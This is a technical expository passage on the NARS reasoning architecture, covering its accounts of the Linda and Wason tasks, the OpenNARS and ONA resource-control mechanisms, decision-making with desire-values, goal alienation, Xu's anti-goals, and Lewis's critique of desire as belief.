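Wang also supports the logic with results from psychology. The human mind evolved under limits like those in AIKR, so he expects a good theory of reasoning under those limits to reproduce some human judgements that count as errors under older theories. *NARS as a Normative Model of Cognition* claims that NARS can account for several such findings together, including the Linda problem and Wason's selection task.

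Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda as a bright, outspoken former philosophy student who cared about discrimination and had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked people whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Most chose the second. By the laws of probability this is a mistake, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

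In NAL, shared properties count as evidence alongside shared instances. Suppose bank tellers have four typical properties, and Linda has one and lacks three. The frequency of "Linda → bank teller" is then 1/4. Suppose feminist bank tellers have those four properties and four more, and Linda has all of the additional ones. The frequency of "Linda → feminist bank teller" is then 5/8. The narrower description fits Linda's properties better, and a person who chooses it is judging that fit.

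That is a plausible account of what people do, but a system that bet on these answers could be made to lose money whatever is true of Linda. With *k* = 1, the two expectations are 0.30 and about 0.61, and Wang interprets an expectation as the price at which the system would bet. A trader could buy a ticket from the system for 30 cents that pays $1 if Linda is a bank teller, and sell it a ticket for 61 cents that pays $1 if she is a feminist bank teller. The system loses 31 cents if both tickets pay or neither does, and $1.31 if Linda is a bank teller but not a feminist. Wang chose the formula so that the expectations of a statement and its negation add up to 1, which prevents a sure loss on any single statement, but not across related statements when properties count as evidence.

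The calculation also depends on which properties the analyst lists. A different list could make "bank teller" the better description, so an analyst who already knows the human answer can always find numbers that fit. For a real prediction, one group of people would have to list the typical properties, and NAL would have to use their lists to calculate how another group will rank the descriptions.

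Far fewer people make the mistake when asked how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers. This known result gives NAL some support, since the wording directs attention to instances and away from properties. But other theories also explain why counting people makes it easier to notice that one group contains the other.

### Wason's four cards

In Peter Wason's task, four cards show A, D, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must choose the cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule. More than 90% of Wason's participants got it wrong, according to Big Think. Many choose A and 4, or A alone.

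The standard answer treats the task as a search for counterexamples, an idea that Language Log's *The Wason selection test* traces to Popper. Wang questions the view of evidence behind this answer. Only counterexamples matter for a universal law, since confirming cases can't prove it, but confirming cases also matter when a rule summarises experience. Under NAL's definition, the A card can provide either positive or negative evidence, the 4 card only positive, the 7 card only negative, and the D card neither. Turning over the 4 is therefore a reasonable way to learn about a rule that may have exceptions.

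This explains why people choose the 4 but not why they leave out the 7, which is just as relevant by the same definition. A system with plenty of time should turn over A, 4 and 7. To account for the usual answer, a defender of NARS has to appeal to limited resources, for example by arguing that recognising the 7 as relevant takes an extra inference, which a hurried reasoner may not make.

Variants of the task are a harder test. According to *A summary of 16 theories of the selection task*, a good theory should explain what happens when the second half of the rule is negative. For the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is not a 4 on the other", the correct cards are A and 4, and people choose correctly more often than they do for the original rule. But here the 7 can provide only positive evidence, and the 4 can provide only negative evidence. If people chose the 4 in the original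 task because they wanted positive evidence, they should now prefer the 7. Many seem instead to choose the cards that the rule mentions.

Stenning and van Lambalgen look for the explanation in how people understand the conditional rule, and they call for a broader range of experiments. Their account and Wang's could both be partly right, since a person who takes "if" to allow exceptions has a reason to look for confirming cases.

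Wang's papers on such judgements, from 1996 and 2001, came after Wason published his task in 1968 and Tversky and Kahneman published their best-known study of Linda in 1983. NARS therefore accommodates results that psychologists had already found, and in Wason's task it needs an added assumption about resources to do so. That assumption could become a prediction if researchers fixed the settings of a NARS implementation in advance and used it to calculate how much more often people should choose the 7 when they have longer to think.

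## How non-axiomatic reasoning systems spend limited time and memory

Anyone who explains Wason's results by limited resources has to specify which inferences a hurried reasoner makes first. NAL doesn't settle this, because its rules only determine what follows from two premises after the system has paired them. A system with 10,000 beliefs has about 50 million possible pairs, and in NARS the *control mechanism* chooses among them. In *The Conceptual Design of OpenNARS 3.1.0*, Wang, Hammer and colleagues (2020) describe the control mechanism of the project's main research implementation. They consider the language and logic relatively stable, but the control mechanism is still under development.

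### Concepts, tasks and beliefs

NAL's basic rules need premises that share a term, so NARS organises its memory by terms. A term such as "robin" has a *concept*, a unit of storage that gives access to the statements that contain the term. The system can reach the belief "robin → bird" from either the concept for "robin" or the concept for "bird". Statements it picks while working inside one concept already share a term, so it doesn't have to search the whole memory for a matching premise.

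*Beliefs* summarise past experience and stay inactive until the system uses them. *Tasks* are work in progress, such as a new judgement to absorb, a question to answer or a goal to achieve. The system rarely finishes a task completely, because new tasks keep arriving and it can't consider every relevant belief.

OpenNARS can store several truth-values for the same statement. Suppose it merges a belief based on nine observations of birds with another based on eleven. It keeps both originals alongside the merged belief. If it later derives a belief that rests partly on the first nine observations, combining that with the merged belief would count evidence twice, but OpenNARS can still combine it with the belief based on the other eleven.

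### Budgets

Each concept and task has a *budget* of three numbers between 0 and 1, as do the links that lead to beliefs.

- *Priority* determines the item's share of processing in the near future, compared with its competitors.
- *Durability* determines how slowly the priority fades.
- *Quality* estimates the item's lasting value and sets a minimum for its priority.

Over each fixed period, an item's priority falls from *p* to *p* × *d*, where *d* is its durability. A priority of 0.8 falls to 0.1 after three periods if the durability is 0.5, but only to about 0.58 if the durability is 0.9. The priority cannot fall below the item's quality multiplied by a constant. If the constant is 0.1, the priority of an item of the highest quality never falls below 0.1.

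Updating every item in every cycle would take too long, so OpenNARS lowers an item's priority only when it puts the item back after using it. It uses high-priority items more often, so it applies a smaller part of the decay to them each time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this only roughly approximates continuous forgetting.

Progress on a task also lowers its priority. For a yes-or-no question, the system measures progress, *h*, as the confidence of the best answer so far and multiplies the question's priority by 1 − *h*. An answer with confidence 0.65 reduces a priority of 0.8 to 0.28. Confidence never reaches 1, so the question keeps some priority and the system can go on looking for a better answer.

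New activity raises priorities. If a task with a priority of 0.6 arrives in a concept with a priority of 0.2, the concept's priority becomes 1 − (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.6) = 0.68. A mention of robins therefore makes the system more likely to return to what it knows about robins, which psychologists call *priming*. The mention may also restart an old task stored in the same concept, and Wang and colleagues suggest this as an explanation of inspiration. When a belief proves useful in an inference, the link to it gains quality and stays active longer.

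### The working cycle

NARS keeps competing items in a fixed-capacity container called a *bag* and draws them at random, with probabilities roughly proportional to their priorities. If a bag contains three items with priorities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the system draws them about 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. If it always took the highest-priority item, it might never reach the others, because it seldom finishes a task. Priorities are also guesses, so occasionally drawing low-priority items helps the system find useful ones it has underrated.

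Wang, Li and Hammer (2018), in *Self in NARS, an AGI System*, describe a cycle of six steps:

1. Select a concept from memory.
2. Select a task from that concept.
3. Select a belief from the same concept.
4. Apply the inference rules that fit the task and the belief, and derive new tasks.
5. Adjust the priorities of the concept, task and belief.
6. Put some of the new tasks into the relevant concepts, and report some of them to the user.

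Only a limited number of rules can apply to one task and one belief, so each inference step takes a short and roughly constant time no matter how much the system knows.

When a bag is full and a new item arrives, the system deletes the item with the lowest priority. Hammer and Lofthouse, who developed another version of NARS, call this *absolute forgetting* and call the change in items' ranking *relative forgetting*. A low-priority belief can be true and well supported, so the system may delete one that it hasn't needed for a while and receive a question about it in the next cycle. The system can also lose new information. In the 2020 design, input and derived tasks first enter a buffer and expire if the system doesn't select them within a short time.

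### One question over several cycles

A simplified, invented example can show how these rules affect an answer. Suppose a user asks whether robins migrate, and the system has four relevant beliefs from separate sources:

- Robins are songbirds ⟨1; 0.9⟩.
- Songbirds migrate ⟨0.8; 0.9⟩.
- Migrants are absent in winter ⟨1; 0.9⟩.
- Robins are absent in winter ⟨0; 0.9⟩, which means that all the evidence is against it.

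| Cycle | Task and belief | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Do robins migrate?" and "robins are songbirds" | a new question, "Do songbirds migrate?" |
| 2 | "Do songbirds migrate?" and "songbirds migrate" | a direct answer, which gains priority as a task |
| 3 | "Songbirds migrate" and "robins are songbirds" | by deduction, "robins migrate" ⟨0.8; 0.65⟩ |
| 4–20 | other work | no change |
| 21 | "Do robins migrate?" and "migrants are absent in winter" | a new question, "Are robins absent in winter?" |
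| 22 | "Are robins absent in winter?" and "robins are absent in winter" | a direct answer, which gains priority as a task |
| 23 | "Robins are absent in winter" and "migrants are absent in winter" | by abduction, "robins migrate" ⟨0; 0.45⟩ |

In cycles 1 and 21 the system uses an inference rule backwards. It takes a question and one premise, and derives a question about the other premise needed to produce an answer.

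After cycle 3 the system can report that robins probably migrate. The question's priority then drops, and the system spends most of its time on other work. In cycle 23 it finds evidence against the first answer. Revision combines the two results into ⟨0.56; 0.73⟩. The new answer is less decisive, but it is based on about 2.7 units of evidence instead of 1.8.

If the user asks the same question just after telling the system about birds in a winter garden, the concepts related to winter have a high priority, so the system is likely to take the winter route first. After three cycles its answer is ⟨0; 0.45⟩, which leans towards no. If it has time for both routes, it reaches ⟨0.56; 0.73⟩ as before, because revision gives the same result in either order. But if it deletes "songbirds migrate" to make room for something else before using it, the answer still leans towards no.

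### Solving problems case by case

Programmers usually solve a type of problem once, by writing an algorithm that the computer then applies to each instance. A sorting program, for example, sorts the list 3, 2, 4, 1 the same way it sorts any other list. Wang (2009), in *Case-by-Case Problem Solving*, contrasts this with how NARS works. NARS has no procedure for questions about migration, or even for the question about robins. It handles each occurrence of a question using the beliefs and time available at that moment.

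Wang acknowledges that NARS follows fixed algorithms for selecting items, applying rules and managing memory, but none of them is an algorithm for the user's problem. An observer could describe the steps that led to an answer as an algorithm, but only afterwards, and the system might take different steps next time. In *From NARS to a Thinking Machine*, Wang concludes that a response depends on the system's whole history, so it is usually not a function of the task alone. The designers of OpenNARS prefer to run it on a single thread for now because debugging is easier when the same initial memory and the same complete input produce the same behaviour.

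NARS has no fixed procedure for solving a problem, so the time it needs depends on what it already believes and what else it is doing. For a sorting algorithm, by contrast, computer scientists can calculate how the running time grows with the length of the list. In *Behavioral Self-Programming by Reasoning*, Wang compares NARS's approach to an algorithm that can stop at any time, and presents it as a response to *combinatorial explosion*, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. NARS explores as many possibilities as its resources allow instead of looking for a fast algorithm.

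This keeps one hard problem from blocking all the others, but it doesn't make that problem easier. If a lock has a billion possible codes and the system has no information about which is right, it will almost certainly stop searching before finding it.

Wang accepts that the case-by-case approach is more flexible and creative but less predictable, repeatable and reliable. He recommends an ordinary algorithm when the system has the knowledge and resources for one. By that advice, a machine with one known task, such as Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter, should run a program worked out in advance. In *Solving a Problem With or Without a Program*, Wang (2013) argues that a general system should be able to work either way.

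### OpenNARS and ONA

OpenNARS follows the general design closely. Version 3.1.0 adds separate channels for different kinds of input, such as sensor readings and typed sentences. It also monitors how far its goals are satisfied, how much of its experience is new, how busy it is and whether its hardware is working normally. At first these four measures only influence the priority of tasks entering the system, but its designers intend to let them affect other operations later.

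Hammer and Lofthouse's *OpenNARS for Applications* describes ONA, a version of OpenNARS for practical use. ONA keeps NAL but replaces much of the control mechanism. OpenNARS starts a cycle by drawing a concept at random, whereas ONA starts with an *event*, a statement with a truth-value and a time. ONA keeps events in a fixed-size queue and always takes those with the highest priority. It combines each event with beliefs from a limited number of related high-priority concepts, so a single cycle can include several inferences.

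New input has a priority of 1. ONA calculates the priority of a derived event by multiplying the priority of the event that led to it, the priority of the concept that supplied the belief, the expectation of the conclusion, and 1 / log₂(1 + *n*), where *n* measures the conclusion's complexity. For the statement "robin → bird", *n* is 3 and the last factor is 0.5. If the other three factors are 1, 0.8 and 0.9, the derived event has a priority of 0.36. A chain of inferences therefore loses priority as it gets longer. When no new input arrives, all priorities fall towards zero, so the system is ready for new events after a busy period.

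ONA uses a strict queue, so a low-priority event cannot be selected early, and newer events may push it out before its turn comes. The OpenNARS designers wanted to avoid this disadvantage.

For long-term storage, ONA ranks concepts by usefulness rather than priority. It divides the number of times it has used a concept by one more than the time since the last use to get *r*. The usefulness is *r* / (*r* + 1), which lies between 0 and 1. Suppose ONA has used one concept 100 times, most recently 999 time steps ago, and has just used a new concept for the first time. The old concept's usefulness is about 0.09 and the new one's is 0.5, so ONA removes the old concept first if memory is full. If it uses neither for another 99 steps, the values fall to about 0.08 and 0.01, and the new concept is now more likely to be removed. This gives ONA a short period in which to use a new concept again before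 it becomes a likely candidate for removal.

ONA learns what leads to what from a *sliding window* that contains only the most recent events. If the window contains a switch press followed by a light coming on, ONA forms or strengthens the hypothesis that pressing the switch turns on the light. It can't learn directly from two events too far apart to appear in the window together. Hammer (2022), in *Reasoning-Learning Systems Based on Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System Theory*, notes that recent versions have replaced the window with a separate component for reasoning about time, which can also use derived events.

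In OpenNARS for Applications (ONA), the concept for each outcome stores up to a fixed number of hypotheses about what produces that outcome. When the list is full, ONA removes the hypothesis with the lowest expectation. If the goal is to turn a light on, ONA can check the list for that outcome without searching the rest of memory.

Counting failed predictions could also use up memory, because the system would have to remember each prediction and decide how long to wait. ONA avoids this by adding a little negative evidence as soon as the switch is pressed. If the light comes on, the positive evidence outweighs it.

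### DriftScript

NARS programs use a formal language called Narsese, whose dense symbols are hard for newcomers to read. Brady (2026) presents DriftScript, a language that replaces many of these symbols with words and is then translated into Narsese. For example, "Robins are birds" becomes `(believe (inherit "robin" "bird"))`. In 15 sample programs, DriftScript used 36% fewer symbol characters than Narsese but 68% more characters overall. Brady did not test whether people find it easier to use.

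The language runs with DriftNARS, a modified version of ONA. It lets the programmer specify how long the engine should reason, but doesn't change how it reasons. In one example, the program enters the statements that robins are birds and birds are animals, runs five cycles, queries whether robins are animals and runs five more. The answer has a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.81, and its recorded creation time shows that the engine derived it before the program entered the question. Brady warns that the engine may fail to find a plan with several steps even when it has all the necessary beliefs, because success depends on the number of cycles, the priorities of the concepts and the threshold for acting.

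### Other architectures built for scarce resources

Eric Nivel, Kristinn Thórisson and colleagues designed AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture, for similar conditions. It stores knowledge as many small models, each of which predicts that one pattern of events will follow another. AERA can run a model forwards to make a prediction or backwards to turn a goal into a subgoal. It tracks how often each model's predictions come true and stops relying on models that often fail. A scheduler ranks pending jobs so that AERA does the most important and urgent ones first when it can't do them all.

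Ben Goertzel's OpenCog Hyperon keeps its knowledge in a shared network called the Atomspace, where different reasoning and learning methods can work on it. Its approach to attention comes from earlier OpenCog systems and works like an economy with two currencies. *Short-term importance* influences how much processing an item gets, much like priority in NARS, and *long-term importance* influences whether the item stays in memory. An item earns currency when it proves useful, loses some as rent while it holds the system's attention, and passes some to related items. The supply is limited, so any currency an item gains must come from elsewhere in the system, whereas in NARS many priorities can rise at once.

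Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, calls Wang's definition of intelligence the most important so far but finds the word "adaptation" too broad, because it also covers species evolving and even sand taking the shape of a bucket. Thórisson therefore proposes adding "discretionarily constrained" before "adaptation". Unlike evolution, an intelligent agent must be able to adapt within limits set by itself or someone else, such as not breaking the dishes while washing them or finishing before noon.

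NARS can represent time limits as goals, but it can't guarantee that it will meet them. A task's priority expresses its urgency relative to other tasks, not a fixed deadline. For example, a system told to wash the dishes by noon may not finish in time if more urgent tasks arrive during the morning.

### Hand-made rules without guarantees

The main objection to this kind of control is that its designers chose the budget rules by hand, and no theorem shows how well a system that follows them will perform. Wang and colleagues say they write such a rule by listing the measurements that seem relevant, combining them with operations such as "and", "or" and averaging, and extending the result to numbers between 0 and 1. The system may adjust some parameters, but it doesn't learn the rules from experience. Multiplying a question's priority by 1 − *h* when an answer appears is reasonable, but so is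 multiplying it by (1 − *h*)². With an answer at a confidence of 0.65, the first rule leaves the question with 35% of its priority and the second with about 12%, so the second would move the system on to other work much sooner.

The designers reply that no control strategy can be optimal under AIKR, because different strategies suit different situations and the system doesn't know which situations it will face, or even how likely each one is. Many designs can be reasonable, each with its own "personality". Wang and colleagues say this doesn't make all designs equally good, and they expect to revise their rules after further analysis and testing.

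This reply is a convincing answer to anyone who demands the best strategy for every possible future, but weaker guarantees may still be possible. Oesterheld and colleagues proved a minimum for their agent's long-run average reward, even though that agent, like NARS, doesn't know the probabilities of future situations. Nobody has proved a comparable result for the budget rules of NARS.

Researchers could also compare budget rules by experiment. Wang and colleagues say the control mechanism should raise total progress on all tasks, weighted by priority. Researchers could give two versions of NARS the same stream of tasks and score them on this objective, fixing the weights in advance so that neither version can improve its score by changing its priorities. Existing comparisons suggest that control matters a great deal. Hammer and Lofthouse report that ONA consistently solved a tool-making puzzle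 within 30 inference steps, while OpenNARS often needed 100,000 or more. But ONA also separates reasoning about actions from other reasoning, so the puzzle result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from its budget rules.

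## How non-axiomatic systems form goals and decide

NARS works out what to do by making inferences about goals, which its control mechanism selects along with its other inferences. It has no separate module for decisions. *Assumptions of Decision-Making Models in AGI* (Wang and Hammer, 2015) contrasts this design with decision theory and reinforcement learning. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can work on problems of any kind.

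### Four assumptions about decisions

Wang and Hammer identify four assumptions in the traditional models: the agent chooses from a given list of actions, has probabilities for the states each action may lead to, has one function that gives every state a value, and has enough resources for the computation. They accept that many applications meet these assumptions but argue that a general-purpose system doesn't.

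Nobody can list everything the robot might do, because it could combine steps such as opening a window, lowering a blind or fetching a fan in countless ways. Composing a good option is often harder than choosing between finished ones. NARS therefore considers one possible goal at a time and decides whether to pursue it. An operation, such as opening the window, is a goal that the system can achieve directly by running a routine. For any goal, the system may pursue none, one or several of the means it finds. If someone does list all the actions and allows only one to be chosen, evidence for one action counts against the others, and Wang and Hammer claim that NARS then makes the traditional choice. They give no proof, and the claim holds only if NARS can represent how much is at stake.

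The second assumption requires a full description of each state. In an open world such states hardly ever recur, so an agent can't learn from experience what follows them. NARS uses beliefs of the form "if this condition holds and the system performs this operation, that consequence follows". The belief "if it is cooler outside, opening the window cools the room" covers only part of the situation, leaving out details such as traffic noise. Such beliefs may also conflict, so they need not fit any single set of probabilities. The objection that states hardly ever recur applies to standard reinforcement learning more than to AIXI, which predicts from its whole history and doesn't need recurring states.

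Wang and Hammer object to a single value function because a general system has several goals at once, and these may change or lack a common scale. They think using money as a common measure is not always natural or justified. NARS works out how desirable an event is by considering one goal after another.

Even an efficient algorithm may sometimes be too slow. NARS makes decisions case by case, as it does with other problems, and takes as many inference steps as it has time for.

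### Desire-values

Wang and Hammer define the desire-value of a statement *S* as the truth-value of "*S* implies *D*", where *D* stands for a state in which all the system's goals are satisfied. *D* is virtual, meaning the system doesn't store it and nobody has to describe it. *D* lets the system calculate with desires using the same formulas it uses for beliefs. In an idealised case, a desire-value can be calculated by counting consequences. If realising *S* would have four consequences, three good and one bad for the system's goals, the desire-value of *S* is ⟨0.75; 0.80⟩.

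Suppose the robot's goal of a cool room has the desire-value ⟨1; 0.9⟩, and its belief that opening the window leads to a cool room has the truth-value ⟨0.9; 0.9⟩. By deduction, opening the window gets the desire-value ⟨0.9; 0.73⟩, which has an expectation of 0.79. If the robot acts when the expectation is above an illustrative threshold of 0.7, it opens the window.

Suppose the robot also has a goal of keeping the room quiet. On its own, this goal gives opening the window a desire-value of ⟨0; 0.5⟩, equal to one unit of negative evidence. Revision combines the two values.

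| Goals considered | Desire-value of opening the window | Expectation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool room | ⟨0.9; 0.73⟩ | 0.79 | open |
| Cool room and quiet | ⟨0.66; 0.79⟩ | 0.62 | leave closed |

If the robot has to decide before it considers the noise, it opens the window.

The numbers depend on a formula that the designers of NARS have not settled. Xu points out that Wang's book on the logic doesn't specify how to calculate desire-values for particular rules, and that some earlier practice used only the product of the two confidences. With that formula, the first desire-value would be ⟨0.9; 0.81⟩, and the expectation after revision would be 0.69, just below the threshold.

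### The same choice by expected utility

An expected-utility maximiser needs utilities for both outcomes on one scale. Suppose a cool room has a utility of 10, the noise −4, and a warm, quiet room 0. If opening the window cools the room with probability 0.9 and always lets in noise, the expected utility of opening it is 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5. This is higher than the 0 for leaving it closed, so the agent opens the window. If the noise has a utility of −10 instead, the total is −1 and the window stays closed. This agent has no threshold for acting, unlike the robot in the second row of the table, which leaves the window closed although the evidence still favours opening it.

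Wang and Hammer don't require an exchange rate between coolness and quiet, but confidence values partly serve as one, because a goal with higher confidence has more weight in revision. Confidence also measures how well the system knows that an action affects the goal, and the formulas don't separate these two uses.

For example, suppose the robot desires quiet as strongly as coolness, so that it avoids noise with a confidence of 0.9. After one noisy experience with the window, its belief that opening the window causes noise has a confidence of 0.5. The opposing desire-value is then ⟨0; 0.45⟩, and the expectation for opening the window is 0.65. After 99 such experiences without exception, the belief's confidence is 0.99, the opposing value is ⟨0; 0.89⟩ and the expectation falls to 0.25. The noise now counts about ten times as much, although its volume has not changed. A Bayesian with the weak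 prior corresponding to *k* = 1 would have raised the probability of noise from 0.75 to 0.995. If noise had a utility of −4, its expected disutility would have risen by only a third.

In the NARS result, a serious drawback counts for little when there is little evidence for it. After a single noisy experience, no goal, however important, can contribute more than one unit of evidence against opening the window. One could defend this as caution about poorly tested beliefs.

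### When ONA acts

In Hammer's algorithm for ONA's decisions, the system takes a goal from its queue and goes through its stored hypotheses about how to reach it, each with a precondition, an operation and a result. ONA calculates a desire-value for each hypothesis's operation in two deductions, one from the goal through the hypothesis and one that takes account of whether the precondition holds now. If the highest expectation among these desire-values is above the decision threshold, which the designer sets, ONA executes that operation. Otherwise it derives the preconditions as new goals.

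Suppose the robot has to stand at the window to open it and believes with confidence 0.9 that it is standing there. The second deduction lowers the desire-value from ⟨0.9; 0.73⟩ to ⟨0.9; 0.59⟩. The expectation is 0.74, so the robot still opens the window.

If the robot is in the hall, the precondition fails and "be at the window" becomes a derived goal with the value ⟨0.9; 0.73⟩. In the robot's experience, walking from the hall has always brought it to the window. It holds this belief with a confidence of 0.9, and is equally confident that it is in the hall. Two more deductions give walking the desire-value ⟨0.9; 0.48⟩. The expectation for walking is then 0.69, so with a threshold of 0.7 the robot stays where it is. Each extra step in a plan lowers confidence, so a threshold that works for a single action can block a sound two-step plan.

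The derived goals join ONA's queue, which ranks each by the expectation of its desire-value multiplied by the priority of its parent goal.

ONA starts with no hypotheses, so it sometimes ignores the rule and executes a random operation, which Hammer calls *motor babbling*. Reinforcement learners explore in a similar way, often on a schedule that reduces exploration over time. ONA instead explores less when it has a well-supported way of reaching its goal, so it can resume exploring if the environment changes.

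Hammer's published algorithm handles one goal at a time. It doesn't include the revision in which the noise counted against opening the window, so the goal of a cool room would be enough by itself to trigger the operation. Hammer says that ONA can work on several goals at once but leaves the demonstration to a later publication.

### Derived goals and their conflicts

In *Operations and Goals* (2022), Wang, Hammer and Johansson explain that a system's initial goals come from its designers and users. The system derives the rest by working backwards from a goal until it reaches operations it can execute. For example, a robot with the goal of cooling a room derives the goal of opening the window, and from that the goal of moving to the window.

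The system derives each goal as a means to one end, without checking its effects on all the others. Two goals can therefore require opposite actions even if the user's requests were consistent. Even unrelated goals compete for time and memory. Wang's online book *A General Theory of Intelligence* compares the outcome to a "resultant force", because at any moment many goals pull the system in different directions.

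When NARS derives a goal, it first uses the goal to adjust the desire-value of the corresponding event, and it pursues the event only if the resulting value is high enough. This limits the damage from conflicts between goals. Wang's course notes, *Problem Solving and Decision Making*, apply the same process to goals from the user. A user's command is therefore strong evidence that an event is desirable, but other goals can outweigh it.

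### How goal alienation arises

NARS processes a derived goal independently of the goal it came from. For example, a robot that derives the goal of opening a window from the goal of cooling a room may keep trying to open the window after the room is cool. In a conventional program, by contrast, a subroutine stops when the routine that called it stops.

Suppose the robot opens the window every evening through a hot summer, and then the owner installs air conditioning. An open window now lets in warm air, but months of use have given the goal of having the window open a high desire-value. The robot may therefore keep opening it and prevent the room from cooling. This is called goal alienation, in which a means becomes an end and conflicts with the goal it once served.

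The robot can correct itself if it selects the new belief about warm air while working on the goal of a cool room. The desire-value of an open window then falls, just as it did when the robot considered the noise. But the control mechanism has to select that belief and goal together from everything in memory, and nothing guarantees that it will do so soon.

*A General Theory of Intelligence* traces the mechanism to the psychologist Gordon Allport, who in 1937 called it *functional autonomy*. People who first played music or games for a practical purpose may later play for fun. Wang adds that many high achievers enjoy their work for its own sake. He regards the motives that distinguish people from other animals as highly alienated from their biological origins.

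Wang lets derived goals become independent for two reasons. Remembering where every goal came from, and checking it each time, would take too many resources. A derived goal may also remain useful after its parent goal is gone, because the parent may return or other goals may need it. For instance, a window opened for one goal also provides fresh air.

The design in Wang's *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* (2012) does not guarantee that derived goals will stay consistent with the goals the user entered. In the online discussion *Pei Wang: Motivation Management in AGI Systems*, a reader asked whether Wang meant that practical methods must produce inconsistent goals or that inconsistency was desirable. Wang's online book supports the first reading. Wang argues that if a designer allowed only derived goals that the system could prove consistent with the original ones, the result would be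 a conventional program with no intelligence.

By this argument, a system can't completely check every goal, but it may have the resources for a partial check. NARS already keeps limited records of where its beliefs came from so that it doesn't count evidence twice. It could keep similar records for its most influential derived goals and re-examine those goals from time to time. Some alienation would remain, though probably less of it in the goals that most affect the system's behaviour.

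### Xu's button

Goals to avoid something have caused a different problem. Xu's *Anti-Goal Reasoning* describes a system with a button that it can press and a light that is sometimes on. It has learnt two things:

- If the light is on and the system presses the button, it gets hurt ⟨0.7; 0.99⟩.
- If it presses the button, it doesn't get hurt ⟨0.9; 0.99⟩. This belief covers all its presses, whether or not the light was on.

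The system's goal is to avoid being hurt. It should leave the button alone when the light is on and has no reason to press it otherwise. But designers of NARS have often expressed "avoid being hurt" as the goal "not hurt". Pressing is usually followed by "not hurt", so the system concludes that pressing is a good way to achieve its goal. The belief about the light counts against pressing, but its frequency is only 0.7, compared with 0.9 for the belief in favour. The system may therefore press the button when the light is on, even though pressing it then usually hurts.

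Xu traces the paradox to two meanings of "not hurt" as a goal. If the system is trying to bring about the absence of hurt, anything usually followed by that absence looks like a means to it. If the system is trying to avoid hurt, only the causes of hurt matter. An action usually followed by no hurt may not be preventing it, since doing nothing may be just as safe.

His remedy is a separate kind of statement, the *anti-goal*, for an event that the system avoids. Its *aversion-value* is the truth-value of "*S* implies not-*D*", where not-*D* is the opposite of the desired state. If *A* leads to *C* and the system avoids *C*, it should avoid *A*. The system turns an aversion-value into a desire-value by swapping the positive and negative evidence.

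Xu explains the paradox by comparing the strength of the beliefs. Working his figures through the deduction and revision formulas gives these expectations for pressing:

| How the system represents "avoid being hurt" | Light off | Light on |
|---|---|---|
| As the goal "not hurt" | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| As the anti-goal "hurt" | 0.54 | 0.43 |

With a threshold of 0.7, the first system always presses the button and the second never does.

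Anti-goals also fill a gap in Wang and Hammer's account of opposing goals. They say that deduction gives an action a low frequency when it conflicts with a goal. But under the present deduction formula, a conclusion with a frequency of 0 also has a confidence of 0, so the robot's goal of quiet would have no effect on whether it opens the window. If noise is an anti-goal instead, deduction makes opening the window an anti-goal too, and swapping the evidence produces a value such as ⟨0; 0.5⟩.

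Sometimes avoiding harm requires action. Xu adds an internal operation called *prevent*, which turns the anti-goal "hurt" into the goal "prevent hurt". To learn that an action prevents something, the system needs to compare what happens with and without the action. If a hot machine overheats without a fan but not with one, the system can conclude that the fan prevents overheating.

Xu tested these rules in a minimal program with four situations. Pressing a button when a light was on brought food in the first situation and caused hurt in the second. In the third, food followed the light unless the program pressed the button, and in the fourth, hurt did. Each run lasted 160 cycles, and the program could press at random in the first 80. Afterwards it pressed to get food and to prevent hurt, and refrained when pressing would cause hurt or prevent food. The tests confirm that the rules produce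 the intended behaviour when the evidence is nearly unanimous, but they don't cover the mixed evidence of the original paradox or conflicting goals.

Xu also cites an experiment by Guitart-Masip and colleagues in which people learnt more easily to act for a reward, or hold back to avoid punishment, than to act to avoid punishment, or hold back for a reward. His theory fits this pattern, because the two harder tasks require the system to learn about prevention first. But the experiment, from 2012, predates his theory, and Xu acknowledges that Guitart-Masip and colleagues explain the result by a very different mechanism.

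A reinforcement learner picks the action with the highest expected return, even if every option's expected return is negative. Xu's system performs an operation only if that operation has enough support of its own, and otherwise does nothing. The difference is smaller when the reinforcement learner can also choose to do nothing, as it often can.

The 0.54 in the table reflects a limit of the new rules. Under them, a 10% chance of being hurt counts slightly in favour of pressing, because most of the evidence is that pressing is harmless. A stronger aversion can't change this, since its confidence is already 0.99 and can't exceed 1. An expected-utility maximiser can refuse a small chance of disaster if the disaster has a very low utility. For NARS to do the same, its designer would have to make the risk itself an event to avoid, for example by giving the system the belief that pressing always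 exposes it to danger.

### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

Wang and Hammer call their treatment of goals "desire as belief" and cite Price's *Defending desire-as-belief* (1989). Price defended the idea against the philosopher David Lewis, who attacked it in *Desire as Belief* (1988). Following Hume, Lewis held that only desires move us to act, and that we use beliefs to work out how to satisfy them. His opponents think that some beliefs, such as the belief that something would be good, can amount to desires.

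*Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* (1995) states the desire-as-belief thesis exactly. Under this thesis, every statement *A* has a corresponding statement *A*°, which means that *A* would be good, and the probability of *A*° equals the expected value of *A*. Lewis used decision theory to show that, except in trivial cases, the two numbers can't remain equal as a person learns.

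In a small example of the conflict, *A* is "the window is open" and *A*° is "it would be good for the window to be open". A person gives *A* a probability of 0.5 and *A*° a probability of 0.6, and regards them as independent. An open window has a value of 1 if it is good and 0 if it isn't, so the expected value of *A* is 0.6, as the thesis requires.

A reliable friend then reports that at least one of the two statements is true. This rules out only the case in which the window is closed and opening it would not be good, which had a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The probability of *A*° rises to 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. But the expected value of *A* is an average over the cases in which the window is open, and the report rules out none of those, so it stays at 0.6. The desire and the belief no longer match.

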